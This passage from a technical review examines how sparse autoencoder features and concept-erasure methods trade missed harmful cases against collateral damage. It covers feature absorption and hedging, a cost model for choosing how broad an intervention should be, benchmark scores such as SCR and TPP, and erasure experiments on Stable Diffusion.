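Zhang, Yuan and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia-160m, a small open language model, using families of nouns from WordNet. For each family, they measured how much better the SAE's decoder directions matched the parent than the children, on average. The theory predicts that this gap is smaller in families with a higher boundary. In the 50 families used to develop the measure, the correlation between gap and boundary was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11, after controlling for family size. In new families it was −0.61 and −0.91. The correlations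 were weaker when they replaced the real children with children from other families.

These figures support the formula less than they seem to. The boundary for each real family used its total number of children as k, instead of the number present together. Once family size is held fixed, the boundary depends only on α², so the correlations mainly show that SAEs favour the parent direction more when its children are alike. The measure also replaced a preregistered test that failed. That test measured how often a family's members shared the same strongest latent, and it required a correlation of −0.6 or lower but produced +0.41. The paper attributes the failure to a bias from family size. The replacement was specified before it was tried on new families, but it used a different way of finding the parent direction at each layer.

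In *HiPACE*, adding a parent direction at layer 6 raised the model's preference for words in the parent's category by a median of 0.052 on the logit scale. Adding a child direction raised it by the same amount, while random directions had almost no effect. The parent and child effects are both tiny, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer the broad direction to the narrow one.

The two meanings of absorption lead to opposite advice. If the broad latent has gaps, as with "short", a developer who ablates it should also look for narrower latents. If the children have merged, ablating the broad latent affects them all, and the developer can't ablate a latent to target just one. The paper says that its theorem doesn't predict the kind of gap that Chanin and colleagues measured.

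### Dictionaries that are too small

Using a smaller dictionary for a broad intervention reduces absorption but can introduce another problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. If an SAE has too few latents to give each of two correlated features its own, the latent for one picks up part of the other. Unlike absorption, which comes from the pressure for sparsity, hedging comes from the reconstruction error and doesn't require one feature to imply the other.

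Their simplest example has one latent and two features. The parent is present in a quarter of inputs, and the child in a fifth of those. In terms of fraud, 20% of inputs are (1, 0), some other fraud, and 5% are (1, 1), phishing. The rest contain neither. If the latent has direction (a, b) and length one, and reads and writes along that direction, the average reconstruction error is

0.30 − 0.20a² − 0.05(a + b)²

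A pure fraud latent, (1, 0), has an error of 0.05 because it misses phishing's own part whenever phishing occurs. The best direction is about (0.97, 0.23), with an error of 0.038. Training therefore pushes the latent toward a mixture of mostly fraud and some phishing. The SAE they trained ended up with almost the same mixture, with the child's share at about a quarter of the parent's. Phishing never occurs without fraud, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire more often, and a higher sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case.

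Ablating this latent turns other fraud into (0.05, −0.22) and phishing into (−0.17, 0.72). Unlike an ablation affected by absorption, it acts on both, but it pushes other fraud away from phishing and removes slightly too much fraud from phishing messages. The errors would be harder to predict in a real dictionary, where one latent could contain small parts of many concepts. If two features rarely occur together, the latent for one contains a negative component of the other, so ablating it adds a little of the other feature to inputs that lacked it.

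To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE, added 64 latents, and trained it further alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had contained parts of the newly represented features, those parts should move out of them. They compared the old latents' decoder directions in the two versions and counted only changes that aligned more with the new latents than with random ones. They used decoders because absorption does not change the parent latent's decoder.

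In tests on Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents or fewer, and it never reached zero. In a separate case, a single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most in the new latent's direction represented "rel", an attribute web pages use for several kinds of link. Before the addition, ablating the "rel" latent would also have removed part of the style-sheet concept.

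Using a small dictionary to reduce absorption therefore has a drawback for a broad target such as fraud. The fraud latent may fire on more kinds of fraud, but what the intervention removes from each will also depend on which concepts the dictionary was too small to include.

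## How can missed cases be weighed against collateral damage?

A broad latent can miss cases because of gaps in its coverage, but a set of narrow latents can miss cases too, and the two options may disturb very different numbers of harmless requests. To choose between them, a developer has to weigh missed cases and disturbed requests on one scale. The simple model below illustrates how to do this, using invented numbers.

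### A simple cost model

Let π be the share of requests that are harmful. The miss rate m is the share of harmful requests that the intervention leaves alone, and the collateral rate g is the share of harmless requests that it damages. If damaging one harmless request costs 1 and missing one harmful request costs R, the average cost per request is

C = πRm + (1 − π)g

Doing nothing misses everything and damages nothing, so it costs πR.

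Suppose a developer already has some narrow features and is considering one more. The new feature would catch a further share Δc of harmful requests and damage a further share Δg of harmless ones, counting only requests that the existing features don't affect.

1. The cost of misses falls by πRΔc.
2. The cost of collateral damage rises by (1 − π)Δg.
3. The extra feature pays if the saving is larger, which means

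R > (1 − π)Δg / (πΔc)

The right-hand side is the number of harmless requests newly damaged for each harmful request newly caught. If 1% of requests are harmful, a feature that catches another 2% of harmful requests and damages another 0.3% of harmless ones has a ratio of about 15. Features added later tend to have higher ratios, because earlier features have already caught many of the harmful requests that the later ones detect.

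The same rule can compare a broad feature with a set of narrow ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. The broad feature covers 80% of the harmful requests and damages 10% of the harmless ones. Ten narrow features together cover 70% and damage 2%.

| Choice | Harmful requests caught (of 100) | Harmless requests damaged (of 9,900) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 100R |
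| Ten narrow features | 70 | 198 | 30R + 198 |
| One broad feature | 80 | 990 | 20R + 990 |
| Broad feature with absorption | 70 | 990 | 30R + 990 |

R is the number of damaged harmless requests that are as bad as one missed harmful request. The broad feature catches ten more harmful requests than the narrow features but damages 792 more harmless ones, so it is the better choice only if R is above about 79. The narrow features are better if R is between about 3 and 79, and if R is below about 3, it is better not to intervene.

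If absorption cuts the broad feature's coverage to 70%, it catches no more than the narrow features and still damages 792 more harmless requests, so it is worse at every value of R. A cut to 75% doubles the threshold for R to 158. This assumes that the gaps affect only harmful requests, but a real gap might also spare some harmless ones.

The threshold also depends on how rare the harm is. If one request in 1,000 were harmful instead of one in 100, the broad feature would need an R of about 799.

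Small test sets can make the comparison almost meaningless. If the developer estimates each coverage from a separate sample of 100 harmful requests, the 95% interval for the ten-point difference runs from about −2 to 22 points. The threshold R above which the broad feature is the better choice could then be as low as 36, or there might be no such threshold. With 1,000 requests in each sample, the threshold would lie between roughly 57 and 127.

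Category utility, a measure psychologists use to explain why people prefer "chair" to "furniture", also trades breadth against distinctness. It gives one best level for a given set of features and frequencies, whereas the best level in the cost model also depends on R, which can change while every measurement stays the same. Two developers, one worried about small scams and the other about biological weapons, could see identical rates of misses and damage and rightly choose different levels.

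### Weights in a real system

Some developers set weights of this kind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes are small classifiers that take the activations of Google's Gemini models as input, and the work informed probes that Google has deployed.

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold at which the probe flags a request by minimising a weighted average of error rates. They gave missed attacks a weight of 5, false alarms on ordinary requests a weight of 50, and false alarms on "hard negatives" a weight of 2. Hard negatives are harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. The researchers wanted the probe almost never to flag ordinary requests but could accept occasional flags on hard negatives.

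These weights apply to error rates, and ordinary requests greatly outnumber attacks, so the weights don't make one false alarm ten times as bad as one missed attack. The cost model gives the miss rate a weight of πR and the collateral rate a weight of 1 − π, so a ratio of 5 to 50 means that R = 0.1(1 − π)/π. R would be about 10 if 1% of requests were attacks and about 100 if 0.1% were. In the earlier example, an R of 10 would make the narrow features the best option and the broad feature worse than doing nothing.

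A single collateral rate can also hide large differences between harmless requests. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of short hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. These are false alarms from a monitor rather than damage from editing activations, but an edit aimed at cyberattacks could also affect harmless security questions most. A developer can estimate the harm to each group of harmless requests separately, by multiplying the group's share of traffic by its damage rate and by the harm of damaging one such request, and then add the results.

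### What the model leaves out

The model treats each request as either affected or unaffected, but an intervention can weaken a concept without removing it. Stronger interventions usually cover more and damage more, so comparing a strong broad intervention with a weak narrow one gives poor evidence about granularity. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) cites a result that how interventions compare depends on how researchers set their strength.

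Even at matched strengths, the choice may depend on R. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) compares two ways to make a model forget a person's identity. Projecting the activations directly removed the target slightly better, while projecting through an SAE changed other content less, with a drift score of 0.0065 compared with 0.0078 for direct projection.

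Removing several narrow features may also have the effect of removing a broad one if they overlap enough. Suppose the vectors for ten kinds of fraud share a component of length 1, and each adds its own component of length 0.5, perpendicular to the shared component and to the other nine. Projecting out one kind's direction shortens the shared component to 0.45, and projecting out all ten shortens it to 0.16. The developer targeted only narrow features but removed most of what the model represents about fraud in general, including what it might use to warn people about scams. Ablating the ten latents instead of projecting out their directions would avoid this on texts where none of the latents fires.

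Another omission is harm that nobody foresaw. If 20% of harmful requests were of kinds not on the narrow list, the ten narrow features would cover 56% of harmful requests instead of 70%. If the broad feature still covered 80%, its threshold would fall from 79 to 33. However, a broad target can also miss new cases. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6% of short attack prompts but 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story.

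The model also assumes that a developer can measure the joint effect of a set of features, which is harder than testing them one at a time. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) offers a measure of how far features interact. It keeps different subsets of a group of latents, records the model's behaviour each time, and fits the best formula in which each latent adds a fixed amount. The additivity residual is

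SAR₁ = variance in behaviour that the formula leaves unexplained / total variance in behaviour

If it is zero, adding up the effects of single latents predicts the effect of any combination. A second version, SAR₂, also accounts for effects that appear only when two particular latents are both present.

The number of latents removed is a poor guide to how much damage an intervention does. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a classifier that recognises actions in videos from SAE latents. Ablating the 50 latents with the most weight lowered its accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, but accuracy partly recovered when 100 were ablated. The paper attributes this to interactions between latents that count for an action and latents that count against it. In an SAE trained differently, ablating just ten latents lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%.

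### Two ways to measure the trade

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, introduced two scores that test how well ablation isolates a concept. Both begin by training a linear probe for the concept and choosing the latents that matter most to it. The selection score for latent a and concept c is

I(a, c) = (dₐ·P)(mean activation on texts with c − mean activation on texts without c)

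Here dₐ is the latent's decoder direction and P is the probe's weight vector. The first factor measures how strongly the latent pushes the probe towards "yes". The second removes latents that fire just as much on unrelated texts. A latent with a dot product of 0.5 and mean activations of 2 and 0.4 scores 0.5 × (2 − 0.4) = 0.8.

This score favours latents that fire on much of the concept. Suppose fake bank messages make up a tenth of the fraud texts. A latent that fires at strength 10 on those messages alone has the same mean as one that fires at strength 1 on every fraud text. A latent for a rarer kind of fraud would need to fire even more strongly to reach that mean, so a short list of latents is likely to leave it out.

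Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether ablation can remove one concept from a classifier that has mixed it up with another. It automates a method called SHIFT, in which a person picks out the irrelevant latents. In one version:

1. Researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier learns to rely partly on gender.
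2. They ablate the N latents with the highest absolute selection scores for gender.
3. Without retraining the classifier, they measure how well it identifies professions in a balanced set that also contains female professors and male nurses.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy before ablation, and A_abl is its accuracy afterwards. A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the best ablation raised accuracy on professions from 72% to 91% and lowered accuracy on gender from 77% to 52%, close to guessing. If A_oracle were 95%, the score would be 0.83. Missing some gender latents or removing information about professions would lower the score.

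Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) doesn't need two correlated labels. Researchers train a separate probe for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists. They ablate the latents selected for one class and measure how much the accuracy of every probe falls. Let Aⱼ be the accuracy of the probe for class j before ablation, and Aᵢⱼ its accuracy after the ablation of class i's latents. In terms of accuracy drops, which is how *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) defines it, the current score is

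TPP = mean of (Aᵢ − Aᵢᵢ) − mean of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) for i ≠ j

The 2024 paper's formula used maximums instead of means. If ablation lowers the targeted probes' accuracy by 30 points on average and the other probes' accuracy by 4, TPP is 0.26. Drops of 50 and 24 points give the same score, although the collateral damage is six times as large.

Subtracting one effect from the other implies a particular value of R. If accuracy drops behaved like coverage and collateral rates, maximising TPP would be the same as minimising the cost with R = (1 − π)/π, or 99 when 1% of requests are harmful. In the earlier example, the broad feature would score higher, at 0.70 against 0.68 for the narrow features. A developer with an R of 20 should choose the narrow features instead.

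Some unlearning studies divide one effect by the other, but an intervention can score well on this ratio while missing most cases. A feature that covered 1% of fraud and damaged 0.01% of harmless requests would have a ratio of 100, far better than either option in the example, even though it would miss 99% of the fraud.

### How many latents to ablate

Both scores depend on N, the number of latents ablated. In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues raised N until different SAEs gave clearly different scores. They needed a higher N for larger models and described choosing the best N as an open problem.

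Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) later included both scores in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight measures, and used it to test more than 200 SAEs. They tried values of N from 5 to 500 and focused on 20, because a person can inspect 20 latents by hand. The relative performance of SAE designs stayed similar from 5 to 50 but changed at 500.

Chanin's audit of SAEBench gives scores for two dictionaries trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over five runs:

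| Latents ablated | SCR, 16,000 latents | SCR, 65,000 latents | TPP, 16,000 latents | TPP, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

With ten latents ablated, SCR is much higher in the smaller dictionary, as would happen with feature splitting. In that dictionary, SCR falls when more than 50 latents are ablated, probably because the extra latents carry information that the classifier needs. The number of latents ablated therefore partly determines how broad an intervention is, even when the target's name stays the same.

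SAEBench found the same pattern more widely. At a fixed N, SCR got worse in larger dictionaries for most SAE designs, though generally not for Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several levels at once. Karvonen and colleagues suggested that splitting or absorption was responsible. The same N is a smaller share of a larger dictionary, but they concluded that this wasn't the whole explanation, since the decline persisted across a range of N.

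### Can developers trust these scores?

Chanin's audit bases its case against SCR and TPP on the noise and the decline during training described earlier, and also on tests with artificial activations whose true features were known. These tests used *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark with 16,384 features, about two-thirds of them arranged in trees of parents and children.

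Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations and compared their scores with how closely their decoder directions matched the true features. The correlation between SCR and this match was 0.65 with ten latents ablated but −0.64 with 500, so at 500 the SAEs that matched the true features better tended to score worse. TPP had almost no correlation with the match at ten latents. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it on SCR.

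SCR's correlation with quality also varied with details that should matter little. It ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the artificial data with different feature frequencies or strengths, though each variant had only five trained SAEs.

A version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets was the most reliable measure in the audit, but it can't replace them here. It measures only whether latents fire, so it can't test what happens when a developer removes those latents. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions among its latents, which would make ablation remove the wrong things, sparse probing scores barely changed, while SCR fell from 0.21 to about zero. SCR therefore responds to a broken intervention, even though it ranks working SAEs poorly.

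RAVEL, another test in SAEBench, is a better option for interventions. It checks, for example, whether an edit can make a model place Paris in Japan without changing the language the model associates with Paris. Its disentanglement score averages success at the intended change with success at leaving other attributes alone. The score varied by only 0.2% between repeated runs and fell from 0.70 to 0.29 when Chanin shuffled the decoder. Like TPP, RAVEL weights the two effects equally, so a developer still has to look at them separately.

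Researchers continue to use SCR and TPP despite the audit. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) call SAEBench the standard benchmark in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* and report both scores. They found that TPP hardly changed when they trained SAEs on 5 million activations instead of 500 million, and inferred that separating classes takes relatively little data. Given Chanin's results, TPP may instead be bad at detecting improvement.

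The procedure behind TPP is more useful for choosing a level than the score. The standard classes, such as professions or product categories, are all at about the same level, so the score doesn't compare a parent concept with its children. A developer could instead train probes for each kind of fraud and for harmless neighbours such as fraud prevention and genuine bank alerts, then ablate a broad latent and a set of narrow ones separately. Reporting each probe's drop in accuracy would let the developer apply their own R. They would also need to test the model's answers, because later layers can still use a concept that a probe no longer detects.

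A developer who can't settle on a value for R can set a limit on collateral damage instead. For example, SAEBench's unlearning test considers only settings that preserve more than 99% accuracy on unrelated questions, then picks the one that leaves the model worst at questions about hazardous biology. In the earlier example, a 5% limit on damaged harmless requests would rule out the broad feature, no matter how dangerous the extra requests it would have caught.

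## Does erasing a category from an image generator erase its members?

To compare a broad target with narrow ones, a developer needs to measure what erasing each one removes and damages. This is easier with image generators than with language models. Everyday objects have clear taxonomies, in which a bus is a vehicle and a fork is not. A classifier can also check whether a picture shows a bus, but checking whether a language model retains the concept of fraud is much harder.

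Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available diffusion models. A diffusion model produces a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step, guided by an encoded version of the prompt. Concept erasure means stopping such a model from drawing something while keeping its other abilities. Most erasure methods change the model's weights or the guidance it gets from the prompt, without using SAE latents or other interpretable features, so their results are evidence about concept hierarchies more than about SAEs.

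### What survives when "vehicle" goes

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 79 common objects in 11 broad categories. Each object has 64 prompts, one with just its name and 63 that add a size, colour, material or some combination of these, such as "small red wooden car". They tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE and RECE rewrite some of the model's weights with a formula, ESD retrains them, and AdvUnlearn also trains against prompts designed to bring the concept back. MACE and SPM train small add-on modules.

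The main test of hierarchy erased a broad category by name, prompted the model for members of that category, and used a classifier to sort the pictures into the 11 categories. If erasing "vehicle" also erased specific kinds of vehicle, the classifier would label few of those pictures as vehicles.

| Erased category | Pictures still in the category, before erasure | After erasure, range over six methods |
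|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 97% | 89–97% |
| Vehicle | 96% | 92–95% |
| Food | 94% | 88–94% |
| Animal | 93% | 90–95% |
| Outdoor | 91% | 89–93% |
| Appliance | 91% | 88–91% |
| Sports | 88% | 81–85% |
| Accessory | 92% | 75–82% |
| Electronic | 86% | 79–81% |
| Kitchen | 95% | 59–66% |
| Indoor | 86% | 57–62% |

Saha and colleagues report that accuracy stayed between 80% and 100% in eight categories, though in their figures only seven stayed above 80% with every method. Some of the category names are odd targets. "Indoor", for example, is not a name for a teddy bear, so it is unclear what erasing that word should do. Furniture, vehicles, food and animals are fairer tests, and erasing those categories barely affected their members. For example, all six methods stopped the model from drawing food when the prompt asked for "food", but it still drew pizza.

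The way these methods define their goal suggests why. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, describe an objective that earlier methods share in various forms:

L = ‖ε′(e) − ε(t)‖² + ‖ε′(n) − ε(n)‖²

Here ε is the noise that the original model predicts for a prompt, and ε′ is the edited model's prediction. The first term makes the edited model predict for the erased prompt e what the original predicted for a replacement t, such as an empty prompt. The second keeps its prediction for a neutral prompt n unchanged. If e is "vehicle", the formula has no term for "car", so the edit affects cars only to the extent that the model processes "car" in the same way as "vehicle".

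In the earlier vector example, removing fraud left the part specific to phishing. Here, the part specific to a car seems to be enough to draw one. The comparison is loose because these methods don't project out a direction. Feature absorption may be a parallel, since it also involves narrower latents carrying the broad concept, but nobody has shown that it causes this failure.

Erasing an object by its own name worked much better. On average, accuracy on the object and its 63 variants fell from 93% to between 23% and 34%. Variants with more added attributes survived more often. After Saha and colleagues erased "bird", for instance, the generator still produced red birds whichever method they used. The benchmark has no true subordinate categories such as "sports car", so it doesn't show whether those would survive.

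An erased concept can also return without its name. Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, tested 11 methods on 18 concepts and found cases in which a concept reappeared when a prompt only implied it or named something similar. They combine four measures into one score:

M = (M₁ × M₂ × M₃ × M₄)^(1/4)

The first of the score's four components measures how well the model follows the rest of a prompt that names the erased concept. The second measures how well the erasure holds when the concept is only implied. The other two cover unrelated prompts. The score multiplies all four, so a method that fails completely on one gets zero overall.

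### Damage to the neighbours

Erasing an object also impaired the generation of concepts that Saha and colleagues wanted to keep. Accuracy on all other concepts fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, with the largest drops for those closest to the erased object. After they erased "cup", the share of recognisable wine glasses fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%.

Attributes of an erased object could also move to another object. When prompted for a wooden bench and a bird, a model that could no longer draw the bench might draw a wooden bird. The classifier found the attribute on the wrong object in 35% of pictures before erasure and in 52–61% afterwards. A test that checked only for benches and birds would count such a picture as a success.

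Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, organised a benchmark of more than 100 concepts by how they relate to the erased one. For visually similar objects, they might erase "cat", test words such as "kitten" and "tabby" that should go with it, and then test tigers and cheetahs, which should stay. They also tested Receler, which trains small erasing modules against adversarial prompts. The shares of pictures that a classifier recognised, averaged over ten erased concepts, were:

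| Method | Erased concept | Synonyms and close variants | Similar concepts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% |

Both kinds of error appear in every row. Close variants survived more often than the erased concept itself, and erasure also damaged untargeted neighbours. UCE did the least damage but also removed the least.

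Another group of tests is labelled "subset–superset", but its example concerns siblings, checking whether a model can still generate guppies and koi after "goldfish" is erased. The damage was worse here, with accuracy on the concepts to keep falling from 92% to 67% with MACE, 60% with AdvUnlearn and 37% with Receler. Receler had spared similar-looking objects about as well as MACE did, so a method's collateral damage in one group of neighbours poorly predicts its damage in another.

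Erasing a concept also impaired the generation of things that people often mention with it, such as the moon when "sun" was erased. In this group, MACE reduced accuracy from 89% to 71%. The moon is not a taxonomic neighbour of the sun in the way that a koi is of a goldfish. The damage fits Nava and Wyart's account of language models, in which words that occur together get similar vectors. Erasing fraud could likewise damage the warnings and advice that appear alongside scams in text.

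Explicitly protecting neighbouring concepts helped only partly. Amara and colleagues erased "cat" while setting the method to preserve related animals such as tigers and panthers. Pictures of the protected animals improved, though some distortions remained. As they added more animals to the protected list, the model gradually began generating cats again.

The measured damage depends heavily on the test. UCE lowered scores by about 2 percentage points on similar concepts in Amara and colleagues' benchmark and by 25 points on all other concepts in Saha and colleagues'. The two benchmarks use different concepts and prompts, so absolute figures from one don't apply to the other.

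### What should replace the erased concept?

Erasure methods usually map an unwanted concept to something generic, such as an empty prompt. Bui and colleagues tested whether a better replacement would reduce the damage. They chose 25 concepts in five groups (dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment) and generated 500 pictures of each before and after every erasure. They measured damage as

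Δ(e, j) = G₀(j) − Gₑ(j)

where G₀(j) is the share of pictures of concept j that a classifier recognised at first, and Gₑ(j) is the share after the erasure of e.

The damage stayed mostly within the group when the replacement was an empty prompt. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, removed it completely and weakened the other four breeds, but hardly affected trucks or churches. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote, a small shelter for church bells. The original model drew these recognisably only about 60% of the time, and almost any erasure made them worse. A concept that a model draws unreliably may therefore need checking even when it is unrelated to the target.

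The damage was also asymmetric: erasing one concept could hurt a second more than erasing the second hurt the first.

They then erased one concept from each group with seven different replacements:

- A synonym did the least damage, but it was also the least effective at removing the concept.
- Two closely related concepts, such as another breed of spaniel, preserved the other concepts best among replacements that worked.
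- A broader concept, such as "dog", did not preserve them as well as a close relative did.
- Two unrelated concepts performed about as badly as the empty prompt.

So the best replacement for a narrow concept was a sibling rather than its parent. Bui and colleagues turned this finding into a method that searches for a replacement automatically. It looks for a concept that the edit would otherwise disturb, which favours close relatives, but whose pictures differ from the target's, which rules out synonyms.

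A safety intervention that copied this rule could backfire, because the closest relative of a harmful concept may also be harmful. Replacing fake bank messages with fake parcel notices would preserve the model's other abilities but would not reduce the harm. Genuine bank alerts would be a better replacement, if they are close enough to the fake ones to limit damage to those abilities.

### Erasing members while protecting the parent

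Some newer methods use the hierarchy directly. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that as more celebrities were removed from Stable Diffusion with existing methods, the model got worse at drawing people in general. The earlier calculation predicted a similar effect from many narrow erasures, since projecting out all ten kinds of fraud removed most of what they had in common.

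Their method, SuPLoRA, works as follows:

1. A language model sorts the concepts to erase into groups under a shared parent. Macaws, jays and bald eagles go under "bird".
2. Each group gets one small add-on to the weights, instead of one for each concept. If a layer normally turns an input h into Wh, it now produces Wh + ABh, where A and B are small matrices.
3. Before training, they choose B so that Bh is approximately zero when h encodes the parent. They then freeze B and train only A.
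4. Training reduces the model's attention to the erased concepts in the parts of a picture that show them, and keeps the rest of the picture intact.

Suppose "bird" is (1, 0), "macaw" is (1, 1), and B picks out only the second number. Then Bh is 0 for "bird" and 1 for "macaw". Whatever A learns, the add-on can't change how the layer handles "bird", so it can act only on what is specific to "macaw".

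They erased 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four pornographic concepts together, and compared SuPLoRA with eight other methods, including these three:

| Method | Erased objects still recognised | Other objects recognised | Erased celebrities still recognised | Other celebrities recognised | Match between pictures and parent concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 7.8% | 47.9% | 9.9% | 73.6% | 24.8 |
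| MACE | 9.2% | 50.6% | 6.3% | 78.5% | 25.5 |
| SPM | 65.0% | 63.5% | 10.0% | 78.5% | 26.0 |
| SuPLoRA | 4.2% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 83.4% | 26.1 |

Grouping the concepts contributed little to this result. When Tu and colleagues gave each concept its own add-on again, accuracy on the concepts to keep fell only from 72.9% to 72.5%, although the add-ons needed four times as much storage. When they also stopped protecting the parent, accuracy fell to 67.8%. The gain in selectivity came from keeping the edit away from the parent's direction, which a developer could do without grouping the children. The experiment names every target, so it doesn't show whether erasing 30 concepts also erases related ones that nobody listed.

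### Training latents to fit the chosen level

SAEs offer another route. An earlier method called SAeUron trains an SAE on a diffusion model's activations, finds latents that fire mainly on the target, and multiplies them by a negative number while the model draws. It scores latent i as

score(i) = (latent i's share of all latent activity on target pictures) − (its share on other pictures)

If several concepts share a latent, suppressing it for one concept damages the others. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, address this during training. Their method, SAEParate, gives the encoder an extra layer and adds a second loss to the usual one. For two pictures i and j of the same concept, this loss is

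−log [exp(uᵢ·uⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ·uₖ/τ)]

where u is the pattern of latent activity for a picture, scaled to length one, k runs over every other picture in the batch, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates patterns. The loss is small when pictures of one concept have similar patterns and pictures of different concepts don't. Kim and colleagues then pick latents and suppress them exactly as SAeUron does. One to four latents were enough for each of the 20 objects they erased.

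| Target | What the test measured | SAeUron | SAEParate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object, such as dogs | Target removed | 78.8% | 95.2% |
| | Other objects kept | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| An object in one style, such as cartoon dogs | Target removed | 63.0% | 94.1% |
| | Other objects in that style kept | 17.0% | 93.5% |
| | The same object in other styles kept | 75.8% | 91.7% |
| Golden retrievers | Target removed | 75.0% | 100.0% |
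| | 13 other dog breeds kept | 33.1% | 77.2% |

The gains are largest for narrow targets, which share the most with things the model should keep. On tasks like erasing cartoon dogs, SAEParate averaged 94.5% over four measures, while the best of 11 other methods averaged 65.7%. TRUST, which retrains selected weights, also removed golden retrievers completely but kept only 68.8% of the other breeds.

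Here the labels determine the level of the latents, whereas in an ordinary SAE the training process does. For golden retrievers, Kim and colleagues needed only two labels, one for the target and one for all 13 other breeds together. A developer with examples of fake bank messages and genuine alerts could try the same approach, though Kim and colleagues tested only images.

They also removed five objects one after another. With SAeUron, accuracy on everything else fell from 98% after the first removal to 87% after the third and 5% after the fifth. With SAEParate, it was still 88% after the fifth, but removal of the five targets then ranged from 67% to 98%. Several narrow interventions can therefore cause severe damage together even when each is fairly selective, and avoiding that damage may mean removing each target less completely.

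Kim and colleagues list feature splitting and absorption, two general problems of SAEs, among SAEParate's limitations. In a smaller test, an ordinary SAE removed 58% of targets and a multi-level Matryoshka SAE removed 81%, which rose to 93% when SAEParate's loss was added. On a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, SAEParate removed more targets than SAeUron (72% against 43%) but kept less of the non-target content (60% against 71%). That adaptation was preliminary, and the classifier's training pictures may not resemble the newer model's output.

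### Expanding a broad name into its members

Taxonomies can also help with the opposite problem, when a developer wants to remove everything under a broad name. Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*, leave the model's weights alone and edit each prompt's encoding. Their method, HGSS, first looks for words that match the target. If it finds none, it searches WordNet for words that name a kind of the target, and it uses similarity between word vectors as a last resort. It then subtracts the directions it has found:

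c′ = c − α Σ wₖ(E(tₖ) − E(∅))

Here c is the encoded prompt, α sets the overall strength, and E(tₖ) and E(∅) are the encodings of a matching word and an empty prompt. The weights wₖ reflect how confident the match is. If the developer names "mammal" as the target and the prompt mentions a poodle, HGSS subtracts the direction for the narrower concept "poodle".

To prevent false matches, HGSS ignores very general categories. Otherwise, a car and an apple would count as related because both are objects. It also checks compound names as a whole, so a baseball bat does not count as a mammal.

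After HGSS erased a broad category in Saha and colleagues' test, an average of 10% of pictures still belonged to that category. The average was 30% for Semantic Surgery, the method that HGSS extends, and 81–84% for the six methods that Saha and colleagues tested. HGSS's rate was 1.6% for animals and highest for indoor objects (25%) and kitchen items (19%). Dai and colleagues attribute these higher rates to the cautious rule for compound names.

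The wider coverage made the model less accurate on other concepts. Adding the taxonomy step alone reduced accuracy on related concepts from 31% to 21%. A further step, which keeps colours and other attributes attached to the right objects, brought it back to 30%. These scores are low, but they aren't comparable with the 53–67% reported earlier because the two tests chose the concepts to preserve differently. On another benchmark, the full method removed 94% of target objects instead of 90%, but accuracy on the other objects fell from 98% to 95%.

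### Broad names and narrow targets

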